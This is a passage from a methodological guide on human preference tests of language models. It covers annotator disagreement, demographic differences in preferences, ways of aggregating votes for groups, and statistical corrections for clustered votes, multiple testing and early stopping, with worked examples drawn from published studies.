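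The annotators also seemed to weigh the aspects differently. The researchers tested how well each annotator's aspect votes predicted their overall votes. Engagement and authenticity mattered relatively more for annotators 1 and 3, while annotators 4 and 7 gave high weight to several aspects. These profiles are uncertain because each rests on only 60 overall votes and the aspects overlap.

The researchers conclude that the disagreement came from taste and not from carelessness. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks:

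- **Reading time.** The annotators' median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair, at a steady pace. But 108 seconds for two stories is nearly 600 words a minute, before allowing for six answers. The researchers kept this person's votes because the annotator was a professional reader and because leaving them out changed the results by less than 2 points. Leaving out someone who voted at random would also have changed the overall result by only about 1 point.
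- **Consistency.** For six of the seven, at least one aspect matched the overall vote well (kappa of 0.47 to 0.83). This rules out random clicking on every question. It doesn't rule out choosing a story after a quick skim and then clicking it six times.
- **Unanimous pairs.** All seven agreed on the overall winner in three pairs, which the researchers take as a sign that the annotators could recognize a clear difference. If everyone had tossed coins, about one pair in 60 would have been unanimous anyway.

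The written comments are more convincing. In one pair that split 4–3, an annotator chose the first story because it was "straightforward in depicting the stages of life". Another chose the second because it "delves deeper into the characterization of the humble god". Both had evidently read the stories but wanted different things from them. Such comments, together with the wide range of individual results, make taste the most likely explanation for much of the disagreement.

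Seven students at one university can show that tastes differ, but not how common each taste is. If readers were evenly divided between two styles, a random sample of seven would still split 5–2 or more unevenly 45% of the time, and the system with the majority's preferred style would look better. Some of the apparent disagreement may also be indifference, because the annotators had to pick a winner.

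### When people with the same taste disagree

As the tests with experts showed, people also agree less when the responses are close in quality. Suppose two annotators have exactly the same taste, but each perceives the difference in quality with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. If each system has the better response in half of the pairs, they would agree as follows:

| Real difference in quality | Each picks the better response | The two agree | Agreement coefficient |
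|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% | 0.15 |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 0.91 |

The short-story researchers think this explains part of their result. In an earlier study with the same five aspects but a wider range of stories, including many by weaker systems, the average of five readers' judgements had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. In the new study it was about 0.27. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier readers gave scores from 1 to 5, which carry more information than a choice between two stories. Still, Lee's finding of higher tie rates for closely matched systems on Arena is consistent with this explanation.

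Annotators agree less often when two outputs are nearly equal, but that wouldn't make one annotator favour the reasoning system in 37% of pairs and another in 80%. Researchers can therefore compare the spread of individual win rates with the spread expected by chance. They can also show people some pairs twice. Annotators who repeat their own choices 85% of the time but match other people's only 55% of the time have different tastes, while those who repeat only 55% of their own choices are mostly guessing. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes a three-day retest in which people repeated 68% of their preferences, so much ordinary disagreement may come from individuals changing their minds.

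*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of responses and found that re-reading was associated with agreement between annotators, while longer, looping paths through the text were associated with disagreement. Looping could be a sign of low confidence. Annotators also tended to skip the ends of responses, especially those they rejected, but this wasn't associated with more disagreement.

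When each person casts few votes, chance can easily be mistaken for individual taste. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) conclude that the overall ranking fails most users. They calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users with the Bradley–Terry model, and these rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. But some users had voted only 25 times on a dataset of 20 systems, so a typical system appeared in two or three of their comparisons. A ranking based on so little data would be mostly noise even if everyone had the same taste. With Elo ratings, the same votes gave a correlation of 0.43, which also suggests that the individual rankings are too unstable to interpret.

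One vote per person also can't show how strongly people feel. Suppose 60% of users prefer A by 2 units on the Bradley–Terry scale and 40% prefer B by 5. A gets 53% of the votes, but the average user is better off with B by 0.8 units. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many votes researchers need from each user to rank systems by this kind of average. In the example, A's supporters would choose A 88% of the time and B's would choose B 99% of the time, and researchers would need many votes from the same people to detect that difference. The method assumes that more consistent voters care more, but they may just be better at noticing differences.

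### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences* (2025, first released in 2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two large datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers converted the difference in scores into a preference.

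The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties and slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it. The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted them by cause. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

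| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that people missed or judged differently | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
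| One response complied and the other refused | 5% | 4% |
| Whether the system was able to do the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. This seems plausible, but the method can't fully establish it because the researchers inferred the causes from the responses and didn't ask the annotators. Responses also differ in length in many pairs on which everyone agrees, so without a matching sample of those pairs, we can't tell how often length caused the disagreement. The samples were also small. Even with 100 pairs, the standard error of the 38% figure would be about 5 percentage points.

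The table is still a useful list of things to check in a pilot, because some of these disagreements are avoidable. One HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response described what such a server is like, and the other started acting as one. Telling annotators what the user wanted would settle this disagreement. Instructions can't settle differences in taste, such as whether a poem about refried beans is charming, and a researcher who tries to write one that does is choosing whose taste counts. The causes of disagreement also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why its annotators disagreed so much more about refusals.

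### Experts and crowdworkers

In MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts annotated each pair, so the two groups can also be compared. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, selected 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs in the dataset. Jha doesn't report how often two sets of crowdworkers would contradict each other, which would help show how much is due to chance.

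Despite these reversals, both groups ranked the six systems in the same order. Switching groups moved a typical system's win rate by about 2 points, and most gaps between neighbouring systems were larger. Jha estimates that if ten systems were spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least two changing places. In a test of two systems, one that leads by 10 points with crowdworkers would probably still lead with experts, but one that leads by 2 points might not.

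### HUMAINE: differences by age, ethnicity and politics

HUMAINE is the largest study of how preferences for chatbots vary between social groups. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 systems. They set quotas for 22 overlapping groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in Britain. Each participant chose a topic, chatted with two anonymous systems for at least three turns, and then answered five questions, one on the overall winner and one on each of the four aspects described earlier. The study collected 119,890 votes, with 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons per group.

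To analyse the votes, the researchers gave each system a shared strength plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics:

strength for a participant = shared strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + political adjustment) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the three adjustments together on about the same scale as one. The difference between two systems' strengths, η, goes into a version of Davidson's formula for ties, in which A's share of the decisive votes is 1/(1 + e^−2η). Here is how it works for two imaginary systems and two participants who differ only in age:

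| A's value minus B's | Participant aged 18–34 | Participant aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Shared strength | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Age adjustment | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Ethnicity adjustment | +0.02 | +0.02 |
| Political adjustment | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Sum of adjustments, divided by √3 | +0.21 | −0.13 |
| Total, η | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| A's share of decisive votes | 65% | 48% |

The model estimates all the groups together. It keeps adjustments small unless the votes support larger ones, so a group with an odd result from a few votes stays close to the average. It can also separate the effects of traits that often occur together. If older participants are more likely to be Conservatives, for example, the model compares older and younger people with the same politics. But it only adds the three effects together, so it would miss a preference found only among, say, young Conservatives.

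The last step is to weight the adjustments by each group's share of the population in the census. Suppose the 35–54 group has an age adjustment of zero, and 30% of adults are under 35, 30% are 35–54 and 40% are older. The average age adjustment is 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.30, or −0.03. Divided by √3, this lowers A's lead only from 0.10 to 0.08, although the young and the old disagree about which system is better.

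Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 systems. A system's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth. Older people also chose a tie more often on the overall question, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

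Ranks exaggerate small differences, because many of the lower-placed systems had nearly equal scores. On average, each system appeared in only about 130 to 190 comparisons per group, so chance must have caused some of the shifts. Chance is a less likely reason that age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics, since the groups were similar in size. However, participants chose their own topics, and older people may have preferred different systems because they asked about different things. If so, the study measured differences in use as well as in taste, though this wouldn't matter to a company choosing a chatbot for pensioners.

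Census weights also can't make the participants typical in every way. They all came from Prolific, an online platform, and a 70-year-old who does paid tasks there is probably more comfortable with computers than most people of that age. Prolific also ran the study. It sells researchers access to participants, so it benefits if people believe that the choice of participants matters. The company has published the data, so others can check the analysis.

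Group differences were smaller in some other tests. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a preference test of marketing ideas, participants from Australia and Britain tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3. But the systems were close in every country, and neither age nor gender significantly changed the order. Marketing ideas are a narrower task than open conversation, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict, and age may matter in some tests but not others.

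### One average, separate results or protection for groups

A single average is the natural main result when everyone will get the same system. It uses all the votes, so it is the most precise figure available. But every average gives each group of annotators some weight, even if nobody chose the weights. If 80% of a test's annotators are under 35 and most of the product's users are over 50, the researcher should weight the votes to match the users, or at least say whose preference the result describes.

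Separate results are better when different groups could get different systems, or when a loss for one group would change the decision, but they need far more votes. With 300 independent votes, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is 2.9 points. If the votes come equally from three groups, it is 5 points for each group and 7 for the difference between two of them, so a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. Researchers should choose a few groups before seeing the votes, because searching through 22 groups will probably turn up a striking difference that isn't real. When the groups are small, a model like HUMAINE's is a good compromise.

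Averages can also hide a minority completely. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six systems, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f and 40% rank them in reverse. A second population has ten different rankings, each shared by 10% of people. Each pair of systems has the same win rate in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry model produces the same ranking, with a, b and c on top. Everyone's favourite in the second population is among those three, but 40% of people in the first population like those three least.

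Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule to prevent this. For a list of the top *k* systems, no more than 1/*k* of users should prefer some system outside the list to everything on it. The list a, b, c breaks the rule in the first population, because 40% of people prefer f to all three and the limit is 33%. Researchers don't have to name the groups in advance, which is useful when the important divisions have nothing to do with age or ethnicity. But each user has to compare several systems, so the rule can't be applied to a test with one vote per person.

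Another approach is a maximal lottery, which gives each system a probability instead of a rank. It chooses the probabilities so that a system drawn according to them wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any single opponent. If one system beats all the others, it gets 100%. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same margin, each gets a third. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this method can handle such cycles.

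Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, show that the ordinary version can still neglect a group. In their example, English- and Spanish-speaking users disagree about one of three comparisons:

| First system's win rate | English speakers | Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 vs. system 2 | 80% | 80% |
| System 2 vs. system 3 | 80% | 80% |
| System 1 vs. system 3 | 80% | 20% |

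A small change in who votes greatly changes the result. If 51% of users speak English, system 1 narrowly beats system 3 overall and gets a 100% share, so every Spanish speaker gets system 1, although 80% of them prefer system 3. If 49% speak English, system 3 narrowly wins that comparison, and system 1's share falls to about half.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a "robust" lottery that makes the worst result in any group as good as possible. In this example, it picks system 1 two thirds of the time and system 2 one third. This raises the lowest win rate against any opponent, in either group, from 20% to 40%. English speakers do worse, because a third of the time they get system 2, which most of them like less than system 1. On Arena votes grouped by language, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its choices over four systems. The groups that had done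 worst did better on votes held back for testing, and the best-served groups did slightly worse.

Few companies would assign each user a system at random, and a company that knows a user's language can offer the system that speakers of that language prefer. The lottery is more useful for making a shortlist for people to choose from. But it gives a small group great influence, so a noisy result from a few people can change the outcome.

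With only two systems, a minimum standard serves much the same purpose. A public service that must give everyone the same chatbot could require a new system to win at least 45% of decisive votes in every named group. The groups have to be large enough that they rarely miss this threshold by chance. With 100 decisive votes, an evenly split group would fall below 45% about one time in seven. With five such groups, at least one would fall below it about half the time.

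Whichever result comes first in the report, the researcher should publish every vote with an anonymous code for the annotator and, where privacy allows, the annotator's group. Readers whose own users are older or more expert can then weight the votes differently. Jha could not include HelpSteer2 in the comparison of annotator groups because its published scores were averages with no record of who gave them.

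## Testing whether a difference exceeds chance

The sign test assumes that decisive votes are independent, meaning that knowing one vote doesn't help to predict another. Most preference tests break this assumption in two ways. Several annotators judge the same pair, and if one response contains an obvious blunder, they will probably all vote against it. Each annotator also judges many pairs, and someone who likes one system's style will tend to favour it throughout. Votes that share a pair or an annotator form clusters, and a test that ignores the clustering will find significant differences too often.

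### How much information the votes contain

In the earlier example of three annotators who always agree, 300 votes on 100 pairs were worth only 100. If the annotators agree no more often than chance predicts, all 300 count. For cases in between, *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (votes per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

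Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent votes. With three votes per pair and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, so 300 votes carry as much information as 150 independent ones. The sign test's z is divided by the square root of the design effect, which here lowers it from 2.5 to about 1.8.

Even a tiny correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) analysed an automated test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For one pair of closely ranked systems, the correlation within subjects was about 0.0002, but the design effect was 1.19 because each subject had around 860 questions.

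In human tests, the largest clusters are usually the votes cast by each annotator. In the plan described earlier, 15 annotators cast 60 votes each. If votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.05, or 3.95, and the 900 votes give about as much information as 228 independent ones. Clusters of three votes on the same pair have a design effect of only 1.8, even with a much higher correlation of 0.4.

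Survey researchers routinely allow for this. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), most people rated eight short descriptions each, and the researchers grouped the ratings by person when calculating standard errors. Tests of language models often skip this step. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) estimated average human ratings of messages in a large collection of conversations. Treating messages from the same conversation as independent produced narrower confidence intervals, which, according to the paper, may miss the true value too often.

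### The 2021 results recomputed

Sabour and colleagues applied a sign test to 300 votes per question, three for each pair. The table repeats the calculation for all their comparisons, including the one with EmpDG, an earlier system that bases its replies on the emotion it detects. The last column uses the published kappa in place of the correlation between votes on the same pair.

| CEM compared with | Aspect | Wins–losses | Paper's mark | z if votes are independent | z allowing for shared pairs |
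|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoEL | Coherence | 161–113 | p < 0.05 | 2.90 | 1.98 |
| MoEL | Empathy | 156–114 | p < 0.05 | 2.56 | 1.75 |
| MoEL | Informativeness | 183–92 | p < 0.05 | 5.49 | 3.86 |
| MIME | Coherence | 156–127 | p < 0.05 | 1.72 | 1.26 |
| MIME | Empathy | 151–125 | p < 0.05 | 1.57 | 1.07 |
| MIME | Informativeness | 146–135 | none | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| EmpDG | Coherence | 139–128 | p < 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
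| EmpDG | Empathy | 163–100 | p < 0.05 | 3.88 | 2.73 |
| EmpDG | Informativeness | 143–130 | p < 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

For coherence against MIME, z is 29/√283, or 1.72. The two-sided p-value, which counts results at least as lopsided in either direction, is about 0.085. The one-sided p-value, which counts only leads for CEM, is about 0.042. The paper marks the difference as p < 0.05, which is correct only for a one-sided test. A one-sided test is reasonable if the researchers choose it before seeing the votes. With a kappa of 0.44, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.44, or 1.88, and z falls to 1.26, which is not significant on either test.

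The difference in coherence against MoEL is still barely significant after the correction. The kappa of 0.57 gives a design effect of 2.14, which lowers z from 2.90 to 1.98 and raises the two-sided p-value from 0.004 to 0.047. The paper marks six results as significant at the 0.05 level, and three remain so after the correction.

Some of the significance marks don't match the vote counts, even if we assume every vote is independent. The 139–128 lead over EmpDG has a one-sided p-value of about 0.25, but the paper marks it as below 0.1. The almost identical 146–135 lead over MIME has no mark. The researchers may have used a different version of the test, or the table may contain mistakes.

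The corrected figures are approximations based on published percentages. Kappa covers ties as well as wins and losses, so the correlation needed for the correction could be somewhat higher or lower. The correction also ignores clustering by annotator, because the paper doesn't report how many votes each crowdworker cast. Including it would probably lower the z values further. Anyone with the individual votes could do the calculation properly with one of the methods below.

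### Keeping each pair's votes together

The simplest remedy is to give each pair one score and treat the pairs, not the votes, as the data. Suppose three annotators judge each of 100 pairs, without ties:

| Votes for A | Votes for B | Number of pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 14 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 3 | 28 | 0 |

A has 172 of the 300 votes, or 57.3%, and the sign test gives a z of 2.54 and a p-value of 0.01. The average of the 100 scores is also 57.3%. Their standard deviation is 0.42, so the standard error is 0.42/√100, or 4.2 percentage points. A's lead over 50% is 7.3 points, which gives a z of 1.73 and a p-value of 0.08, weaker evidence than the sign test suggested.

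A tie can count as half a vote for A in the pair's score. A researcher could also count only the majority winner of each pair, but this treats a 2–1 split like a 3–0 one. In the example, A would win 58 pairs to 42, with a z of 1.6.

The second remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole pairs instead of single votes. Each new sample has 100 pairs, some repeated and others missing, and each pair keeps its three votes. The middle 95% of the resulting win rates forms the interval, which in this example runs from about 49% to 66%. Resampling single votes would give an interval of about 52% to 63%, which is too narrow. The same procedure works for Bradley–Terry scores and other results that have no simple formula for the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library for comparing language models, includes a version of it.

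Researchers can also resample annotators, keeping all of each person's votes together. Each method covers only one source of uncertainty: resampling pairs shows how much the result might change if the same annotators judged responses to other prompts, and resampling annotators shows how much it might change if other annotators judged responses to the same prompts.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles both at once. Its simplest form for a preference test is:

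logit P(vote for A) = *b* + pair effect + annotator effect

The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P), so it is 0 when P is 50% and 1 when P is about 73%. The average preference is *b*. The pair effect is positive if A's response to that prompt is better than usual compared with B's, and the annotator effect is positive if that person favours A more than most people do. If *b* is 0.4, the pair effect is 0.8 and the annotator effect is −0.5, then the logit is their sum, 0.7, and the chance of a vote for A is 67%.

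In this model, the pair effects and the annotator effects each follow a normal distribution around zero, and fitting the model estimates the width of each distribution. The estimate of *b* is less certain when the annotators differ more or when there are fewer of them. This form of the model allows only two outcomes, so researchers have to drop ties or use an extended version.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, the study in which seven students compared short stories, the conclusion depends on the analysis. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting won 88 of 140 votes (62.9%) against GPT-4o. The sign test gives a z of 3.04 and a p-value of 0.002, but the researchers' mixed-effects model gives a 95% interval from 45.7% to 80.8%, which includes an even split.

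The students account for nearly all of the variation. The estimated variance is zero for the pair effects and 0.58 for the annotator effects (a standard deviation of 0.76). An annotator one standard deviation below the average would choose GPT-5 about 44% of the time, and one the same distance above it about 78%.

A rough calculation by hand shows where the uncertainty comes from. A win rate of 62.9% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.53. Having only seven annotators adds 0.58/7, or 0.083, to the variance of this estimate, and the randomness of the 140 votes adds 1/(140 × 0.629 × 0.371), or 0.031. The standard error is therefore √0.114, or 0.34, which puts *b* only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. Nearly three quarters of the variance comes from the small number of annotators, so having the same seven people judge more pairs would barely help.

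The researchers tested six questions for each of three comparisons, and the number of results that excluded an even split depended on the method:

| Method | Intervals excluding 50%, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Resampling pairs | 10 |
| Resampling annotators | 5 |
| Mixed-effects model | 5 |

A lead can remain significant after the analysis allows for clusters. In *PLURAL* (2026), people in India, Brazil and Japan compared a system trained to reflect their country's values with the version without that training. In a mixed-effects model with effects for participants, questions and countries, the estimated preference for the trained system was 66% (z = 4.26). The preference was significant in India (72%) and Japan (71%) but not in Brazil (58%). The country effect is the weak point, because three countries are too few to show how much countries vary.

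The researcher also has to decide which effects to include. In their study of citations, Hou and colleagues started with a large set of effects for systems, subjects and question types, then removed those that didn't improve the fit enough. They included none for annotators, although 102 researchers supplied the votes. If some of those researchers voted often and had strong views on citations, the published intervals are too narrow. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends mixed-effects models for comparing several systems but warns that the results depend on specifying the effects correctly, and gives its own first attempt as an example. For most preference tests, the statistical model should at least include effects for pairs and annotators.

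### These annotators or readers in general

The sign test and the mixed-effects model give different results for GPT-5's stories partly because they test different hypotheses. When the researchers resampled only the pairs, GPT-5 led in at least 99.95% of 10,000 samples. So if the seven students read more stories of the same kind, they would almost certainly prefer GPT-5's as a group, but another seven students might not.

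Whether to treat the annotators as a sample depends on the purpose of the test. If a magazine wants to know which system its seven editors prefer, and all seven take part, resampling only the pairs is right because there are no other annotators to generalize to. A company that wants to know what its customers will prefer has to treat the annotators as a sample too. Most published claims are of this second kind, since readers of a paper rarely care about the preferences of its particular annotators. Even then, the interval applies only to people like those recruited.

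Estimates of how much annotators differ are unreliable when there are only a few annotators. With seven people, even if researchers knew each person's true preference exactly and those preferences followed a bell curve, the real standard deviation could be from 0.64 to 2.2 times the observed one. In the short-story study, the pair variance was estimated as exactly zero for six of the 18 results. It is more likely that 20 pairs were too few to detect the differences than that the pairs were all alike.

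With too few clusters, significance tests also give false positives too often. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for one widely used correction, and reports that with 11 to 20, the false-positive rate is 8–12% instead of the intended 5%. Resampling annotators has the same problem, and with seven annotators the interval will typically be about a quarter too narrow.

A safer check for a small panel is to calculate one win rate per annotator and apply a t-test to these rates, which allows for the uncertain standard deviation. With seven annotators, the average must be at least 2.45 standard errors from 50% to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96. Each annotator should judge the same pairs, or at least a random selection of them, so that differences between people don't come from differences between prompts.

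### Models that estimate each annotator's reliability

Some statistical models give certain annotators more influence than others. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, added an "ability" for each annotator, θ, to the formula behind Elo ratings:

P(vote for A) = 1/(1 + e^−θ(R_A − R_B))

R_A and R_B are the systems' ratings, and θ works like the slope in the model of clinicians' judgements. But θ can be negative, which means the annotator tends to prefer the lower-rated system. The researchers suggest warning or excluding annotators whose θ is negative or very low.

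The method predicted votes only slightly better than ordinary Elo when tested on 4,321 Chatbot Arena votes by 42 people who had each voted at least 50 times. Its chance of correctly telling a random win from a random loss was 75.8%, compared with 74.9% for Elo. It did better in simulations in which the researchers altered some annotators' votes, for example by reversing or randomizing them, and it identified those annotators with about 90% accuracy.

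However, an honest person with unusual taste can cast the same votes as someone whose votes have been reversed. The model would give both a negative ability, and excluding the honest person would distort the win rate, just as removing the three people who preferred shorter responses did in the earlier example. The method reasonably assumes that most annotators vote responsibly, but it cannot recognize responsible annotators who disagree with the majority. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mainly captures consistency with other annotators.

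An older model, MACE, has a similar weakness. It assumes that every question has a true answer and that annotators who don't give it are answering out of habit, for example by always clicking the same option. It estimates how often each annotator gives the true answer and normally uses this estimate to weight votes, without discarding anyone. But most preferences have no true answer, so the model may rate annotators with minority tastes as unreliable. Fleisig and colleagues tested spam filters and found that another method, CrowdTruth, narrowed the range of opinions fastest as it removed more annotators.

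These models are useful for questions with right answers, such as which response contains a false date, and for finding annotators whose work should be checked more closely. The main result of a preference test should weight every vote equally among annotators who passed the planned checks.

### Testing several aspects at once

If two systems are equally good and a researcher tests three unrelated aspects at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. The chance is lower if the aspects overlap, but still above 5%. If there were no real differences in the short-story study, about one of its 18 intervals would exclude an even split by chance. Five did, so some of those differences are probably real, but it is hard to say which because the researchers did not correct for multiple tests.

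Holm's method, which the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. The researcher orders the p-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest has to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05. At the first failure, the researcher stops and treats the remaining results as not significant. Here are the corrected results for CEM against MoEL:

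| Aspect | p-value | Holm's limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | 0.0001 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Coherence | 0.047 | 0.025 | No |
| Empathy | 0.081 | Not tested after a failure | No |

So CEM clearly beats MoEL only on informativeness. If the method covers all nine results in the 2021 study, the limit for the second-smallest p-value, for empathy against EmpDG, is 0.05/8, or 0.00625. That p-value is about 0.006, and the figures are too approximate to show whether it falls below the limit.

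The correction should cover every test the researcher ran, so *evalci* applies it to all pairs of systems, not just those a user might want to report. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This method is less strict and suits a search through many aspects or user groups for ideas to test later.

It is often best to choose one primary question in advance and test it at the full 0.05 level. The other aspects can then help to explain the result, with a correction if the report makes claims about them. For a paper about an empathetic system, the obvious primary question is empathy, and CEM's lead over MoEL on empathy has a corrected p-value of 0.08. A researcher who saw the votes first might be tempted to make coherence the primary question, because its p-value is 0.047.

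A claim that a system wins on every aspect needs no correction for multiple testing. If a hospital adopts a new system only when it wins on accuracy, clarity and tone, each at the 0.05 level, testing three aspects makes a mistaken adoption less likely, because the system has to pass every test.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Researchers who check the results as votes arrive and stop once they are significant are more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. Suppose two systems are equally good, and a researcher runs an ordinary test at the 0.05 level after 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 independent votes. In about 14% of such studies, the researcher will find a significant difference. The measured lead will also be exaggerated, because researchers tend to stop when one system happens to be doing unusually well.

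More frequent checks produce more false results. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good systems answering 2,000 questions and checked the rankings 200 times. Methods designed for a single check gave false results in 30–51% of the runs, rather than the intended 5%. With one planned check, their error rates were below 4%.

The simplest way to keep repeated testing from raising the false-alarm rate is to fix the number of pairs and votes in advance and run the test once. If the researcher also wants to test halfway through, a p-value threshold of about 0.029 for both tests keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. A supervisor can still check the data every day for other reasons, such as monitoring reading times or finding broken pages, as long as nobody uses the systems' scores to decide when to stop.

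Other methods let researchers check the results as often as they like. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) describes such methods for surveys in which people choose between profiles, such as those of two job applicants. In a simple version, the researcher starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 each time A wins and by 0.8 each time B wins. If every vote is a fair coin toss, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore check after every vote and declare A the winner if the score reaches 20.

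This freedom makes the test less sensitive. After 120 wins and 90 losses, the score is only about 6, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17. A one-sided sign test planned in advance for that point would give 0.02. The simple bet also needs independent votes, so each pair should count only once. Molitor and colleagues' method allows for several answers from the same person by treating people as the independent units.

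They report that studies using their method often had a better than even chance of stopping early, with samples averaging more than 25% smaller than a fixed sample size. The method is most useful when people join an online test one at a time and the size of the difference is hard to guess beforehand. Another of their rules stops the study once the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it includes an even split. This rule is better for a company that would be just as interested to learn that two systems are about equally good.

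Bayesian methods combine the votes with a prior, a description of which win rates seemed plausible beforehand. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that the conclusions stay valid whatever the reason for stopping, because they depend only on the prior and the data. This is correct if the prior and the statistical model are reasonable, but it doesn't limit the rate of false alarms. Suppose a researcher starts by treating all win rates as equally likely and plans to stop when one system has a 95% probability of being better. This will eventually happen even if the systems are exactly equal. A prior that makes near-equality more plausible reduces the problem, and researchers should report which prior they used.

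The same paper assumes that the questions come from a well-defined population and that the system behaves consistently throughout. The pairs should therefore be in random order. If all the coding prompts come first and the researcher stops early, the result will apply mostly to coding.

### When a few votes decide the result

A ranking can depend on very few votes even when the total is large. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two systems, removes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the change.

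| Dataset | Votes removed to change the leader | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (chats with images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (website design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (80 fixed questions) | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, two versions of GPT-4 changed places. The second-placed version had lost once to Vicuna-13b (ranked 43rd) and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7B (ranked 45th). Such upsets strongly affect the ranking because the ranking model assigns them a very low probability. A loss to an equally strong rival would have had a much smaller effect.

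The method deliberately picks the most damaging votes, and removing two at random would almost never have the same effect. The result mostly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were nearly level, so there was no good reason to call either one the leader. Arena also publishes rankings that allow for statistical uncertainty, but Huang and colleagues found cases in which removing a small number of votes made the leader in these rankings lose its sole lead.

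They suggest that MT-bench held up better because it uses expert annotators and carefully written questions. It also compares only six systems, so the gap between first and second place may be larger than it would be among dozens.

A similar check for two systems needs no special software. In the example with 120 wins and 90 losses, removing two of A's wins raises the p-value from 0.04 to 0.052. This adds little, since 0.04 is already close to the threshold, but it may stop readers from treating 0.04 and 0.052 as opposite findings. The researcher shouldn't delete surprising votes from the data, because a vote for the weaker system may be a misclick but may also come from a prompt on which that system really did better.

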